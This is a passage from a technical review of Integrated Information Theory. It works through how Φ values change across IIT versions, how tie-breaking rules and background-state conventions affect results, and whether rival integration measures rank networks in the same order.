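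The published version has to infer whether C was on. If it was on, only one of the four previous states of A and B leads to the present one. If it was off, all four do. C was therefore off with probability 4/5. Given this, A is certain to be off now if B was off, and has a 0.8 chance of being off if B was on. The same goes for B. The method multiplies the probabilities for the two units, so the chance that both are off now is 1 if both were off before, 0.8 if one was on and 0.64 if both were on. These average 0.81. The probability that both were off before is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 0.31, so the cause is worth

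0.31 × log₂(1/0.81) = 0.094 ibits

Cutting both links removes all of this, as it does with the ordinary mutual copiers, so it is also the value of φ_s. The table uses the IIT 4.0 formula throughout and changes only the assumption about C.

| Assumption about C one step earlier | Cause | Effect | φ_s of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actual state, if it was on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Its actual state, if it was off | 0 | 2 | 0 |
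| Its current state, which is on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inferred probabilities, 1/5 on and 4/5 off | 0.094 | 2 | 0.094 |

No other set of units in this network has a positive φ_s, because C receives no input and neither A nor B affects itself. The convention therefore determines whether the pair is a strong complex, a very weak one or not a complex, and so, under IIT, whether the network has any experience.

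Using the actual past state is accurate, but it makes φ_s depend on information that isn't in the network's present state. Using the current state avoids this but assumes that C was in a state it may not have been in. The published rule needs only the present state and the matrix, but any inference from them requires weighting all past states of the whole network equally. It is hard to see how the axiom of intrinsicality could justify choosing one of the three conventions over the others.

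The change has affected the theory's own examples. In the three-unit network where one pair has a φ_s of 0.17 and the trio has 0.13, the φ_s of one member of the pair by itself fell from 0.06 in the draft to 0.04 in the published paper. The new convention is probably the reason, because the trio has no outside units and its value stayed the same. The pair was the complex in both versions. Mayeux adopted the published convention, while *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) conditions its measure on both the past and present states of the background.

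For a real object, the outside is larger than in any of these examples. IIT 4.0 treats a candidate as part of a "universe" of units, and the published rule infers the past of everything in that universe from its present state. A researcher who studies one brain region would have to end the model somewhere, perhaps at the edge of the brain or the body, and that choice can change the probabilities inside it.

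### Rebuilding the theory on fields

Barrett and colleagues suggest avoiding units and steps altogether by applying a version of IIT to the electromagnetic field. They chose this field because they consider it the only fundamental field that forms very complex configurations. The field would be the substrate of consciousness, and neurons would matter because their activity shapes it. A formula for the information in a continuous field would need no search over grains.

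To deal with memory as well, Barrett and Mediano think the formula might have to use only the shape of the field at a single moment, without reference to past or future states. This would be a major change to a theory that equates existence with having causes and effects. They reply that causes would still matter indirectly, because only a system with complex mechanisms can get into complex configurations. But this is a much weaker role for causes than Tononi and his colleagues intend. Under the new theory, two systems with identical fields at one moment would have identical experiences, even if they would respond completely differently to a disturbance.

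Barrett and Mediano also suggest a less drastic option, in which IIT could build on quantities like the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, perhaps with newer definitions of entropy for non-ergodic systems. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how fast a system produces new information, and mathematicians define it as the least upper bound over all grains. It is well-defined for every ergodic system, so searching over infinitely many grains doesn't by itself make a quantity meaningless.

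Neither proposal has produced a formula to replace Φ, and Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether one can be found. A field theory would also bring back the objection that no longer applies to IIT 4.0. It would need a way to determine where one system ends and another begins, and Barrett and Mediano think this requires a measure of how different two configurations of a field are. Several such measures are available, as with units that have more than two levels, and Barrett and Mediano consider this the hardest of their problems.

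## Whether revisions of the theory changed the values

A field version of IIT would need a new formula, and Tononi and his colleagues have replaced theirs three times since 2004. If the axioms fix one formula, later versions should converge on one set of values. A change of scale would be harmless, like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A revision is more serious if it changes which of two systems is more conscious, or whether a system is conscious at all.

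### What each version measures

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) introduced the first version, which treats consciousness as a system's capacity to integrate information. To calculate Φ, one divides the system in two, puts one half into random states and measures how much information this sends to the other half. One then repeats this in the other direction and adds the results. Φ is the sum at the weakest division. Because this version measures a capacity, it doesn't depend on the system's current state, whereas every later version does.

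| | IIT 1.0 (2004) | IIT 2.0 (2008) | IIT 3.0 (2014) | IIT 4.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is compared | Each half's influence on the other | What the whole and its parts tell about the previous state | All distinctions before and after a cut | Probabilities of one cause state and one effect state, before and after a cut |
| Cuts | Two parts | Two parts in practice | Two parts, one direction | Any number of parts, with directions |
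| Adjustment for lopsided cuts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distance | Mutual information | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Earth mover's distance | Intrinsic difference |
| Causes or effects | Influence in both directions, added | Causes only | The lower of the two, for each mechanism | The lower of the two |
| Reported value | Φ, the influence across the weakest cut | φ, the loss at the weakest cut | Φ, the change in the distinctions at the weakest cut | φ_s, the loss at the weakest cut, and Φ, the sum over distinctions and relations |

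Nilsen and colleagues also mention an intermediate formula, "2.5", which keeps the approach of IIT 2.0 but takes the lower of the cause and effect values.

IIT 4.0 returned in some respects to earlier versions of the theory. IIT 3.0 dropped the adjustment for lopsided cuts, and IIT 4.0 introduced a different one. Albantakis and colleagues also note that IIT 4.0 finds the complex before its internal structure, as IIT 2.0 did but IIT 3.0 did not.

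The revisions also changed the role of the reported number. In IIT 2.0, a single φ both identified the complex and measured its consciousness. IIT 4.0 uses φ_s to identify the complex and Φ to measure its consciousness. In IIT 3.0, Φ counted only the distinctions that the weakest cut affected, whereas in IIT 4.0 it counts all distinctions and the relations among them.

### The same systems under four formulas

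The table compares the values for five small systems across versions of the theory. Hanson and Walker list the IIT 3.0 values for the mutual copiers and the three gates, and the other values follow from the formulas. IIT 1.0 was written for linear systems with continuous states, so the values in its column come from applying the same idea to on-off units over one time step, with every unit starting in a random state.

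| System | IIT 1.0 | IIT 2.0 | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0, φ_s | IIT 4.0, Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-copiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not a complex |
| Coin-flipper and its copier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not a complex |
| Two mutual copiers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ring of six copiers, one unit on | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| OR, AND and XOR gates, only OR on | 1.12 | 1.5 | 1.92 | 0.42 | about 2.8 |

IIT 1.0 and 2.0 measure integrated information in bits, IIT 3.0 in units of earth mover's distance, and IIT 4.0 in ibits. A drop from 2 to 1 between columns with different units is therefore not meaningful by itself. Such columns can be compared only by the order of their values and by which values are zero.

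For the mutual copiers, IIT 1.0 gives 1 bit in each direction. In IIT 3.0, each unit's distinction has a φ of ½, because learning the unit's state moves half the probability from one state of its neighbor to the other. Cutting one link destroys both distinctions, since one unit loses its effect and the other its cause. Each lost distinction contributes its φ times the sum of the distances of its cause and effect from chance, which is ½ × (½ + ½) = ½, so the two together contribute 1.

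The ring extends the mutual copiers to six units, each of which copies the one before it. Cutting one link again destroys two distinctions, so the IIT 3.0 value is still 1 for a ring of any length. The values in IIT 1.0 and 2.0 and the φ_s of IIT 4.0 don't depend on length either, because the weakest division always separates two arcs joined by two links.

Φ in IIT 4.0 does grow with the ring. Each of the six units has a distinction of 1 ibit, with the unit before it as its cause and the unit after it as its effect. The two units on either side of a third both constrain it, and they form a relation of ½ ibit if they specify the same state for it. With one unit on, four of the six such pairs agree, so Φ is 6 + 4 × ½ = 8. The ring that Albantakis and colleagues analyze copies correctly only 98% of the time, which multiplies these values by 0.956 and gives their published Φ of 8 × 0.956 = 7.65.

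The last system is a network that Oizumi and colleagues used to introduce IIT 3.0. It has three gates, each taking input from the other two. A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one input was on. B is an AND gate, which turns on if both were, and C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one was. If only A is on, the previous state was either 001 or 110.

Under IIT 2.0, as Epasto and Nardelli set it out, the whole network has 3 − 1 = 2 bits of information about its past. The weakest two-way cut separates C from A and B. C alone has no information about its own past, and A and B together have 0.5 bits about theirs, which leaves 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Epasto and Nardelli note that the definition allows any number of parts, although researchers had discussed only two. Allowing three parts yields the complete split into A, B and C, and the value rises to 2 bits.

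For IIT 4.0, the two possible pasts are equally likely, so the cause side has a selectivity of ½. The weakest cut replaces all inputs to A and B with noise. A random input turns an OR gate on three times out of four and leaves an AND gate off equally often, so the probability of the present state falls from 1 to ¾ × ¾ = 9/16. This gives

φ_s = ½ × log₂(16/9) = 0.415 ibits

The effect side loses more, and no smaller set of gates has a positive φ_s, so the three gates form the complex.

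Only three distinctions survive in the second stage: B alone (0.28 ibits), C alone (0.50) and B and C together (0.28). A is excluded because IIT 4.0 added a requirement that a distinction agree with the whole system. A's selected effect is B turning on, but the network as a whole is about to turn B off. The relations add about 1.7, so Φ is about 2.8. One tie between purviews could raise it to 2.9.

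### Changes in order and in the verdict of zero

The mutual copiers rank above the three gates in IIT 1.0 and 2.0, below them in IIT 3.0, and above them again in IIT 4.0, by both φ_s and Φ. A change of scale could not reverse the order. Anyone who relied on the theory in 2014 would have concluded that the gates were more conscious than the copiers, and would conclude the opposite today. The IIT 2.0 ranking is less certain, because the two systems tie at 2 bits if three-way cuts are allowed. The reversal from IIT 3.0 to IIT 4.0 doesn't depend on that choice.

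The relative values of the six-unit ring and the pair of copiers also change, though by less. The two have equal Φ in the first three versions, but in IIT 4.0 the ring has twice the Φ of the pair.

The coin-flipper and its copier are integrated under IIT 2.0 but not under IIT 3.0 or 4.0. The value for an XOR gate that receives input from two units and sends nothing back also falls from 1 bit to zero. A purely feed-forward system, meaning one in which influence never returns to where it started, could have a positive φ under the 2008 formula but always has a φ of zero under the later versions. Albantakis and colleagues infer from φ_s = 0 that such a system can't be conscious, whatever it does.

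This zero comes from allowing one-way cuts. Adding effects to causes doesn't produce it by itself. The coin-flipper's state determines the copier's next state, so the pair has 1 bit about its future as well as 1 bit about its past, and neither unit alone has either bit. If one still cuts both directions at once, the lower of the two values is therefore 1.

The result for IIT 1.0 is less clear. Adding the values for the two directions gives 1 + 0 = 1 bit, but Albantakis and colleagues list IIT 1.0 among the versions that require a system to have both causes and effects. If that is a separate condition, the pair does not meet it.

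In every version of the theory, disconnected units have no integration and the mutual copiers have some. The versions therefore agree about the extreme cases that motivated the theory, such as the camera sensor, but disagree about systems that are integrated in different ways, which are the cases where one would need a formula.

### Changes within IIT 4.0

Φ can differ even between versions of the IIT 4.0 paper. Albantakis and colleagues posted a draft in December 2022 and published the paper in October 2023. Both versions give the same Φ for the noisy ring and for two of the circuits that count coins. But the richly connected six-unit lattice went from 24 distinctions and a Φ of 6,747 in the draft to 27 distinctions and a Φ of 11,452 in the published paper.

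The values for a network of five units changed more. Between the draft and the published paper, its distinctions rose from 21 to 23, its relations from 4,760 to 13,740, and its Φ from 10.79 to 22.26. Its φ_s is 1.1 in both, which suggests that the network itself stayed the same. The example is meant to show what happens when one unit, E, switches off. This raised Φ in the draft but lowers it in the published paper.

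The new treatment of background conditions can't explain these differences, because all units of the lattice and of the five-unit network belong to the complex. The differences may come from corrected software or from finer details of the definition. Both papers used the same axioms, so the differences don't show that the axioms failed. They do show how sensitive Φ is, since three more distinctions in the lattice more than doubled the number of relations, which account for most of its Φ.

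### Correction or underdetermination

Proponents see this history as progress. Albantakis and colleagues write that the core theory has remained the same while they have "progressively refined and extended" its mathematics, and they give reasons for the main changes. IIT 2.0 ignored effects, but something that exists must also produce effects. The older distance measures lacked properties that the axioms seem to require, and a uniqueness theorem supports the intrinsic difference. On this view, correcting a mistake should change the value, just as astronomers have revised the distance to the Sun many times without anyone concluding that there is no such distance.

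They can also say that the first two versions aren't a fair test, because nobody had derived the 2004 and 2008 formulas from the present axioms. In 2004 Tononi started from two properties of experience, that it is unified and that a very large number of different experiences are possible. According to Albantakis and colleagues, the theory always began with experience, but the axioms and postulates first appeared explicitly in IIT 3.0. The replacement of the earlier formulas is therefore little evidence about whether the present axioms determine a formula.

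This defense doesn't cover the step from IIT 3.0 to IIT 4.0. IIT 3.0 already had axioms of information, integration and exclusion, and its formula was presented as a translation of them. IIT 4.0 changed the wording. For example, it separates existence from intrinsicality, and its composition axiom now mentions relations. But Albantakis and colleagues describe these changes as refinements to avoid misunderstandings, not as new facts about experience. If the axioms meant the same thing in 2014 and 2023, then people who accepted the same axioms derived two formulas that rank the copiers and the gates in opposite orders.

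Critics conclude that the axioms are too vague to determine the mathematics. Hanson and Walker argue that information can be lost twice, first in going from axioms to physical postulates and then from postulates to a formula. They add that a mathematical choice, such as which distance measure to use, doesn't correspond to any noticeable difference in experience. Introspection therefore can't show which choice is right. The comparison with astronomy is weak because astronomers could measure the distance to the Sun in several independent ways, but nobody has an independent measurement of how conscious two copying units are.

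The history alone can't settle the dispute, because a series of mistaken derivations would look much the same whether or not a correct one exists. A better test is whether an axiom required each change. There is a fairly good case that one was required for one-way cuts, since a unit that never affects the rest of a system is hard to count as part of a unified whole. The case is weaker for redefining Φ as the sum of everything in the structure instead of the loss at one cut. By the composition axiom, experience contains distinctions and relations, but it doesn't follow that the amount of experience is their total. The redefinition also accounts for much of the difference in the table, including the new gap between the ring and the pair.

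The revisions show that the axioms, as IIT's developers understood them in 2014, did not reliably lead to one formula. The 2023 formula may still be the right one. Albantakis and colleagues list several ways IIT could turn out to be wrong, including that the translation from axioms to postulates might not be unique.

### Citing older values

A correctly calculated old value is still the correct result of the formula that produced it. For example, the three gates still have a Φ of 1.9167 under IIT 3.0, given the tie-breaking choices used in the calculation. But this number is no longer the amount of consciousness according to IIT. The value should therefore carry the label "IIT 3.0", and readers shouldn't compare it with a value from IIT 4.0.

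Values from IIT 2.0 need the same care. For a system with one-way influence, a positive φ from 2008 doesn't show that the system is integrated under the current theory. Describing the mutual copiers' change from 2 in IIT 2.0 to 4 in IIT 4.0 as a doubling of their consciousness is also misleading, because the older number measures the loss at a cut, as φ_s does in IIT 4.0, and φ_s is still 2.

The label should also include the set of units the value describes. Hanson and Walker explain that most published IIT 3.0 values come from a single chosen set of units, without a search for the set with the highest value (the complex). They write this quantity as Φ^MIP and reserve Φ^Max for the result of the full search, which the theory identifies with the level of consciousness. For instance, a Φ^MIP of 1.7187 for a three-unit counter doesn't establish that the three units are the complex.

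The published IIT 4.0 values replace the draft values wherever the two differ, so the figures of 6,747 and 10.79 are useful only for the history of the theory. Comparing a counter across versions requires its exact wiring and current state, because circuits with the same function can have different values of Φ. The three-unit counter in Hanson and Walker's list counts to eight, and so do the three circuits in the IIT 4.0 paper, whose Φ values differ widely.

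## Whether one definition gives one value

Under IIT 3.0, the formula for Φ often returns many values for the same units in the same state, because of ties. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, traces the problem to the exclusion postulate, which allows each mechanism only one cause and one effect, those with the highest φ. But nothing guarantees that only one candidate has the highest φ. Tononi conceded in 2012 that when equally large candidates tie, only one is realized and which one is indeterminate.

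### How a tie changes Φ

Hanson and Walker analyze a network of an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B. Each gate takes input from both gates, including itself, and both are now off. Given only that A is off, the previous state can't have been 11, and the other three states are equally likely.

A's cause must be one of three purviews: A's own past, B's past, or both together. Given that A is off now, the probability that it was off before is 2/3, compared with 1/2 without that information. Turning one distribution into the other means shifting 1/6 of the probability, so φ is 1/6. For B's past, φ is also 1/6. For both together, the weakest partition disconnects A from one unit's past, and φ is again 1/6.

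| Purview | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | φ | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A's effects tie in the same way. These ties matter because later steps in IIT 3.0 use the distribution as well as φ, to measure how far each cause and effect moves when the system is cut. If a cut destroyed A's distinction completely, the loss would be φ times the combined distance of the cause and effect from chance. Hanson and Walker get (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36 with the larger purviews and half as much, (1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72, with A's own past and future.

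With the cuts the theory uses, the choice between tied causes and effects can determine whether Φ is zero. B also has tied causes and tied effects, and its distinction has a φ of 1/4. A and B jointly have no distinction. Suppose every tie is resolved in favor of the gate's own past and future. These depend on each gate's connection to itself, which no cut severs, so both distinctions stay unchanged and Φ is 0.

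Now suppose every tie goes to the larger purview, as in PyPhi. The weakest cut severs the link from B to A. A's cause shrinks from both units to A, a distance of 1/6, and B's effect shrinks from both units to B, a distance of 1/4. That gives

Φ = 1/6 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 13/144 = 0.0903

which is the value PyPhi reports.

### Following every branch

Hanson and Walker wrote PyPhi-Spectrum, a modified version of PyPhi that splits the calculation at each tie and follows every branch to find all possible values. Each of the two gates has three tied causes and three tied effects, so the network has 81 possible structures even before a cut. PyPhi-Spectrum computed 83 values of Φ for the network, and because these include zero, IIT 3.0 doesn't determine whether the network is conscious.

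They then analyzed ten systems, nearly all from published work. One was a three-unit part of a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast. William Marshall, Walker and others had published a Φ of 0.09 for it in 2017 and treated integration as a sign that this part of the network might matter biologically. PyPhi-Spectrum gave 244 values for it, from 0.00 to 0.83. If the right value is zero, the three units aren't integrated, and the argument that they might matter biologically because they are integrated fails.

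Of the ten systems, only the pair of mutual copiers, which Hanson and Walker call a photodiode, had a single value. Each copier has one input and one output, so there is only one candidate for its cause and one for its effect. Three systems had both zero and positive values: the AND and OR gates, the yeast model and a network of four noisy AND gates.

The counts probably overstate the problem, because PyPhi-Spectrum pairs every structure before a cut with every structure after it. A tie that the cut doesn't affect can therefore be resolved differently before and after the cut, and the program counts the difference as lost integration. According to Hanson and Walker, the values for a two-unit system typically span about half a bit. If every tie that survives a cut must be resolved the same way before and after it, the values for the AND and OR gates range only from 0 to 0.18, which still includes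 both zero and positive values. The top value comes from choosing the other gate's past and future whenever there is a choice.

The ten systems aren't a representative sample. They have between two and five units, nine of them are deterministic, and most are built from two-input gates. Hanson and Walker chose them mainly because they were small enough to analyze. Even some three-unit systems have thousands of tied structures. The results also apply only to IIT 3.0.

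Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but their argument contains two counting errors. They assume that probability comes in *N* equal portions, each of which can go to any of *N* states, and conclude that there are at most *N*² distributions. The correct upper limit is *N*^*N*. They also count *n*! purviews, whereas *n* units have 2^n − 1. Three units have eight states, which allow up to 8^8 (about 17 million) distributions, and only seven purviews, so two purviews need not share a value of φ. Larger systems can still have ties, however. A two-input AND gate in a network of a million units has causes that tie exactly as they do here.

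### Proposed remedies for IIT 3.0

Oizumi and colleagues choose the largest of the tied purviews, because it specifies more units for the same φ. This rule gave a single positive value for all ten systems, but only because the tied purviews were nearly always A alone, B alone, and the two together. Hanson and Walker found that the rule fails for three majority gates that each take input from all three. When all three are off, the cause purview of any two gates taken jointly is tied among the three possible pairs of units. These pairs are the same size, so the rule cannot choose between them. In such cases PyPhi takes whichever purview comes first in its list, so Φ can depend on the order in which the user lists the units.

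Krohn and Ostwald argue for the opposite rule, that one should choose the smallest purview if causes shouldn't be multiplied beyond necessity. For the AND gate, this eliminates only the purview with both units. A's past and B's past remain tied, and Φ can still be anything from zero (using the gate's own past) to 0.18 (using the other gate's past). According to Moon, they also suggested choosing the purview that contributes most to the structure by producing distinctions of its own, but admitted that this wouldn't work in general.

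Their other proposal is to redefine Φ as a sum using only the φ values, so no distribution has to be chosen and the result is always one number. For the AND and OR gates that number is zero, because the gates' φ values are 1/6 and 1/4 both before and after either cut. Hanson and Walker reject this result because each gate plainly combines information from two sources. They also object that the sum discards the shape of the distributions, which IIT 3.0 uses to describe what an experience is like.

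Moon would exclude all the tied purviews. If a mechanism has two equally good causes, removing either one leaves the mechanism's φ unchanged. Moon argues that neither therefore makes a difference, and in IIT something that makes no difference doesn't exist. The mechanism's cause is then the next best purview that isn't tied. The AND gate has no next best purview, so it loses its distinction. The OR gate loses its distinction too, and Φ is again zero.

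Moon's argument is the most closely tied to IIT's own principles, but it has a gap. If two people hold up a plank that either could hold alone, removing one changes nothing, but that doesn't mean nobody is holding it. Removing both causes would make a difference, and Moon's test never removes both.

Moon also mentions, but does not develop, a "top down" rule that would choose the tied purview that gives the system either the highest or the lowest Φ. IIT 4.0 adopted a rule of this kind.

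### The rules in IIT 4.0

Albantakis and colleagues give rules for five kinds of tie in the 2022 draft, most of them in an appendix:

| What is tied | Rule |
|---|---|
| A system's cause or effect states | Take the state with the highest φ_s, then the one with the highest Φ |
| Partitions of a system | Take the one with the largest loss before division by the number of connections |
| Overlapping candidate systems | Reject all of them and take the next best system that isn't tied |
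| A mechanism's states within one purview | Take the state that agrees with the system's state |
| A mechanism's purviews | Take the purview that gives the highest Φ |

They justify most of these with the principle of maximal existence. The published paper keeps the rules for partitions and candidate systems in its main text, along with the first step of the rule for a system's states.

With the changed formula, the AND and OR gates no longer need any of them. An AND gate that is off stays off whatever the OR gate does, so cutting the link from the OR gate to the AND gate makes no difference, and φ_s is zero.

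The OR, AND and XOR gates from the previous section do need the rules. With only the OR gate on, three cuts tie for the lowest loss per connection. One replaces the OR gate's inputs with noise, another replaces the AND gate's inputs, and the third replaces both. Taking the largest loss of the three gives the φ_s of 0.42 reported above, whereas taking the smallest would give 0.21.

The choice of cause state matters more. The two possible previous states, 001 and 110, tie, and both give the same φ_s. If the cause state is 001, three distinctions agree with it and Φ is about 2.8. If it is 110, the joint distinction of the AND and XOR gates drops out, because its cause is the OR and AND gates both being off. Most of the relations disappear as well, and Φ is 0.9. The rule selects 001. If the highest Φ also decides the tie between purviews mentioned earlier, the result is 2.9.

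For a finite system whose complex is already known, this procedure must return a single Φ, because a finite list of numbers has only one maximum. This improves on IIT 3.0, but the procedure can require a lot of extra computation, since the best purview for one mechanism depends on which purviews the others have. For example, ten mechanisms with three tied purviews each give 59,049 combinations.

A single value of Φ doesn't guarantee a single structure, and in IIT the experience is identical to the structure. Albantakis and colleagues write that any ties left after maximizing Φ would "in general" give structures that are identical from the system's own perspective. This is plausible when the ties come from symmetry, as when swapping two units changes nothing. But they don't prove it, and two different structures could happen to have the same Φ.

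The principle of maximal existence is also a debatable reason for taking the highest Φ, because one could use the principle of minimal existence to justify the lowest value instead. Hanson and Walker argued that any repair would need a further postulate to justify the choice. Albantakis and colleagues can answer that they already use maximal existence elsewhere in the theory, but the axioms don't determine which of the two principles applies to a tie.

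IIT 4.0 treats tied candidate systems differently from tied purviews. It selects one of the tied purviews but excludes all the tied systems, much as Moon would exclude tied purviews. *System Integrated Information* explains that neither of two tied, overlapping systems counts as definite, but the same could be said of two tied purviews.

This rule can also be read in two ways. Suppose units A and B together have a φ_s of 0.5, B and C together also have 0.5, and all three have 0.3. The two pairs exclude each other, and the search moves on to the next best system, which could be the trio. But Albantakis and colleagues also state a condition for being a complex, which is having a higher φ_s than every overlapping system. The trio fails it because both pairs have a higher φ_s. They call the condition sufficient, so the trio might still be a complex. Mayeux defines a complex by this condition,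 which rules the trio out.

Mayeux's formal definitions handle tied purviews with a "selector", which picks one cause and one effect for each mechanism from the tied candidates that agree with the system's state. Each selector gives its own Φ, and Mayeux reports the highest value over all selectors, Φ_max. This matches the rule in the 2022 draft, but the need for this rule confirms that the basic definition of a distinction doesn't determine Φ by itself. Mayeux's lower bound doesn't depend on the choice of selector because it uses only distinctions that every selector must include.

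Mayeux describes the convention for tied partitions as "load-bearing" in the proof that the rings are complexes. But the proof seems to work even if we choose the tied partition with the smallest loss, because it shows that every partition tied for the lowest loss per connection has a loss of at least 4.

### Whether noise removes ties

Moon suggests that noise might resolve ties in real systems. Two measured quantities are almost never exactly equal, and no two neurons respond in exactly the same way.

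Noise that affects every unit equally isn't enough to remove ties. The four AND gates in Hanson and Walker's sample are noisy, but they still gave both zero and positive values because they are identical. *System Integrated Information* describes another noisy network of four units, arranged symmetrically in a ring, in which two different partitions tie for the minimum. Both partitions give a φ_s of 0.3393, so this tie doesn't make the value ambiguous.

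Uneven noise does break ties. Suppose the AND gate in the two-gate network turns on by mistake 1% of the time when only B was on. B's past then has a φ of 0.169, while A's past and the two together each have 0.166, so the gate's only cause is B's past and no tie-breaking rule is needed. If the mistakes happen when only A was on, the cause is A's past instead.

However, the single value then depends on very small differences. If the links between the gates are slightly stronger than each gate's link to itself, every tie goes to the other gate and Φ under IIT 3.0 is close to 0.18. If they are slightly weaker, Φ is close to zero. The two networks could behave almost identically, and a researcher estimating their transition probabilities from data might not be able to tell them apart. IIT 4.0 has a similar problem, since φ_s can also jump near a tie.

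Exact ties are therefore a weak objection to the claim that a brain has a single Φ. Near-ties are also consistent with that claim, but they make the value much harder to measure, because a small error in one probability can move the calculation to a different branch.

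## Whether rival measures rank systems in the same order

Two measures can give different numbers but still rank systems in the same order, and the order is often all a researcher needs. To find out whether integration falls under anesthesia, for example, a researcher only needs a measure that ranks the waking brain above the anesthetized one whenever exact Φ would.

Spearman's rank correlation, r_s, measures this kind of agreement. One ranks the *n* systems by each measure, takes the difference *d* between each system's two ranks, and calculates

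r_s = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, r_s, is 1 when two measures rank systems in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The more familiar Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the values themselves follow a straight line. Even with an r_s of 0.8, two measures order roughly one pair of systems in five differently if their scores follow a bell-curve pattern.

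### Six measures on eight-unit networks

Mediano and colleagues compared six practical measures on networks of eight units with continuous states. Each unit's next state is a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise. They scaled the connections so that, without noise, the most persistent pattern of activity in every network would shrink to 90% of its size at each step. The noise in different units was independent, and every measure used the weakest cut into two halves of four units. The six measures produced only three different orders (1 is the most integrated):

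| Network | Φ_G and synergy, ψ | Whole-minus-sum and Φ* | Stochastic interaction and causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted network optimized for high integration | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unweighted network optimized for high integration | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-way ring with two long-range connections | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Fully connected network | 6 | 6 | 6 |

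According to the preprint's text, only stochastic interaction ranks another network above the one-way ring, but the preprint's table shows that causal density does too. The version published in 2019 has the same table and corrects the text.

The rank correlations between the three orders are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.89, so any two orders disagree about only two or three of the 15 pairs of networks. But much of this agreement arises because the networks differ in how much information they carry over time. In the one-way ring, each unit depends on a different neighbor, so the units stay independent and each carries 1.2 bits, for a total of 9.6 bits. In the fully connected network, all units receive nearly the same input, and the total is 1.3 bits. Five of the six measures can never exceed a network's total, so the fully connected network can score at most 1.3 bits on them. Ranking the networks by total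 information alone gives the same order as Φ_G and synergy.

The ranking under a single measure can also reverse when every connection in a network weakens by the same factor. When Mediano and colleagues scaled the networks to 50% instead of 90%, the two optimized networks had the highest whole-minus-sum values.

They also compared the rankings with the small-world index, which is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short paths between distant units. They report a rank correlation of around −0.4 for Φ_G, Φ* and synergy, and conclude that structurally more complex networks integrate less information. The ranks in their table give −0.2 for both Φ_G and synergy, and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, these correlations are no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

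In the other tests, they varied the correlation between the noise in different units for the two-unit model described earlier, the weighted optimized network, and random networks. For the random networks, they also varied the proportion of possible connections present and averaged 50 networks at each setting.

| As noise correlation rises | Two units | Weighted optimized network | Random networks |
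|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | falls below zero | no negative values | falls |
| Φ* | falls | falls less | rises |
| Stochastic interaction | rises | rises | rises |
| Causal density | falls | falls less | falls |
| Φ_G | constant | rises slightly | rises |
| Synergy, ψ | falls | rises slightly | falls |

Whole-minus-sum and Φ* ranked the six architectures identically, but on random networks one fell while the other rose. The same was true of stochastic interaction and causal density, and of Φ_G and synergy. Identical rankings on one set of systems therefore did not predict how the measures would behave on another.

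*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* offers an explanation for why measures can rank systems differently. It splits the information a system carries over time into components, such as information that both parts hold separately (redundancy) or that only the two parts together hold (synergy), and checks how each measure responds to a system with just one component. Whole-minus-sum, the synergy measure, Φ_G and causal density each respond to a different mix. Most count synergy and ignore or penalize redundancy, but they differ on the other components. Two measures will agree on a set of systems if the components they treat differently are small or happen to vary together, so they may agree on one set and disagree on another.

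Other comparisons have found more agreement. Toker and Sommer calculated seven measures on 15 networks and found fairly weak Pearson correlations. On 100 networks, the five measures fast enough to calculate all correlated strongly, but four of them came from two formulas, each applied to two partitions, so some agreement was to be expected. Liardi and colleagues compared M-information with three other measures of how variables combine and found similar trends in most conditions. But one of the three changed by less than 2% on average as connection strength varied, and they caution that the results may not generalize to other systems.

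The choice of time step is another source of disagreement. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) calculates whole-minus-sum for simple physical models with different interaction strengths. No single ranking of the models holds at every time step, and the values don't track interaction strength.

Similar problems appear in recordings from real brains. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, whole-minus-sum did not differ between awake and anesthetized humans or macaques. In mice and marmosets it was higher under anesthesia, so using it to rank states of consciousness would place the anesthetized animals above the awake ones. It was also negative in several of the datasets.

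### Practical measures and exact Φ

The practical measures might agree with one another but disagree with official Φ. Nilsen and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to calculate Φ exactly under IIT 3.0. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units, with 61,224 states in all. Each unit turned on if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory inputs. The networks had no noise, no outside input and no unit connected to itself.

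The shortcuts described earlier save little computation, but their results correlated strongly with exact Φ. Values computed with PyPhi's "cut one" and "no new concepts" options each had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with exact Φ. Assuming that the complex is the whole network gave a correlation of 0.936, and first removing units that can't belong to the complex gave 0.955.

Most of the simpler measures assign one value to a whole network and not to each state. Nilsen and colleagues therefore compared them with peak Φ, the highest exact value across a network's states:

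| Measure | Needs the transition probability matrix | r_s with peak Φ |
|---|---|---|
| IIT 2.0, peak value | yes | 0.838 |
| IIT 2.5, peak value | yes | 0.832 |
| State differentiation: number of states the network can reach | yes | 0.827 |
| Φ* | no | 0.816 |
| Signal complexity: how poorly a recording compresses | no | 0.722 |
| Total variance of the units | yes | 0.718 |
| Entropy of the states visited | no | 0.711 |
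| Stochastic interaction | no | 0.537 |
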